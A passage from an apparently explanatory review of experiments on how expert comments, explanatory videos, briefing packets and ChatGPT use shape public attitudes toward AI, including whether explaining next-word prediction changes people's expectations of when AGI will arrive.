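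The workers' task contained a second experiment. Each worker rated the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers read comments that were mostly positive about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and others read comments about fashion. In one positive comment, an expert suggested that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired and emotional. In one negative comment, an expert warned that software can discriminate by race even without data on race, because it uses related facts such as where someone lives. The comments about AI changed workers' views on using algorithms in government, even when they conflicted with workers' earlier views. The positive comments still had a small but detectable effect four to seven days later.

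That delay makes the result more convincing than most of the others here, because the video, packet and ChatGPT experiments measured views in the same session. The final survey also appeared to come from a different employer and did not mention the earlier work, so workers had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. An experiment on timelines could use the same method.

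Using ChatGPT changed people's attitudes while working for an algorithm didn't, probably because ChatGPT's users could see how well it did a task. The workers received only a decision and couldn't tell whether it was a good one. They learned more about AI from the expert comments than from the algorithm they worked for.

### Knowledge, pictures and expectations

These experiments measured very different things, and only two of them asked about anything with a date.

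| What people saw or did | Knowledge | Picture of what AI is | Expectations | Other views and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, tool and companion videos | One thing learned, in viewers' own words | Mental capacities, human-likeness | – | Trust, confidence, use of Theta's answers |
| Briefing packets (Hou and colleagues) | Nine-question reading test | Human-like phrases in readers' own descriptions of a chatbot | AI as good as doctors and teachers in 10–20 years; replacement of experts | Responsibility, safety testing, effect on society |
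| Tasks with ChatGPT (Haslberger and colleagues) | – | – | Losing one's own job within five years | Benefits and threats of AI, social policy |
| Algorithmic boss and expert comments | – | – | – | Algorithms in public policy, effort, satisfaction |

None of these studies shows how much people learn from an explanation, which would require giving the same test to people who had read it and people who hadn't. Hou and colleagues tested only people who had just read the articles, mainly to check who had paid attention. Someone can also pass such a test without believing what they read, or remember the phrase "next-word prediction" without being able to apply the idea.

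The two questions about expectations also differ. Whether AI will match doctors in 10 to 20 years depends mostly on AI's abilities, while whether someone loses a job also depends on employers and the law. The British result therefore can't show that using ChatGPT leaves people's timelines for AGI unchanged.

### Could a correct explanation make AGI seem further off?

People who learn that a chatbot works by predicting words may decide it is less clever than they thought, and might then expect AGI later or never. If so, a campaign to teach the public how AI works could lengthen people's timelines even if it didn't cover dates.

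The machine video is evidence against the first step, since it didn't lower ratings of a model's cognitive capacities. Hou and colleagues' plain packet about language models bears on the second. Among readers who gave a definite answer, the share who expected AI to match human doctors in 10 to 20 years fell from 40% to 35%. The fall wasn't statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from a drop of about 11 points to a rise of about 1. It is weak evidence that the packet lengthened timelines, because the share also fell among readers of the packets about recommendation systems, who learned nothing about how language models work. It fell by 6 points with human-like wording and by 2 points with plain wording. Perhaps people became more cautious just from answering the question again.

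After people read the packet about language models with human-like wording, the share who expected AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34%, while the share for doctors stayed at 39%. The plain version hardly changed the share for teachers. This difference may be due to chance, because it was the most favourable to human-like wording of 26 comparisons, and one or two would look this strong by chance. If it is real, phrases like "the model thinks" could make human-level AI seem slightly closer than a description of the mechanism does.

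The language-model packet also combined an explanation of how models learn with OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, which compared the model's results on difficult tests with those of PhD students. The explanation could have lowered readers' expectations of AI, and the test results could have raised them. Researchers would have to present the two in separate texts to measure each effect.

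An explanation's effect should also depend on what people believed before. Someone who thought a chatbot followed fixed rules or looked up stored answers may be impressed to learn that it can write sentences nobody has written before, while someone who thought it had a mind like a person's may be disappointed. One could then expect AGI sooner and the other later, and these changes could cancel out in the average, as reactions to Menon and Zhang's vignettes may have done. Asking people beforehand how they think a chatbot works would help show whether this happens.

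Tone could matter as much as content. The machine video said that models "simply predict what word comes next", but also that they learn from text that would take a person thousands of years to read. The first statement could prompt doubt and the second awe. Both are accurate, but neither indicates when AGI will arrive, so anyone who changes their predicted date after watching has probably reacted to how simple or impressive the process sounds.
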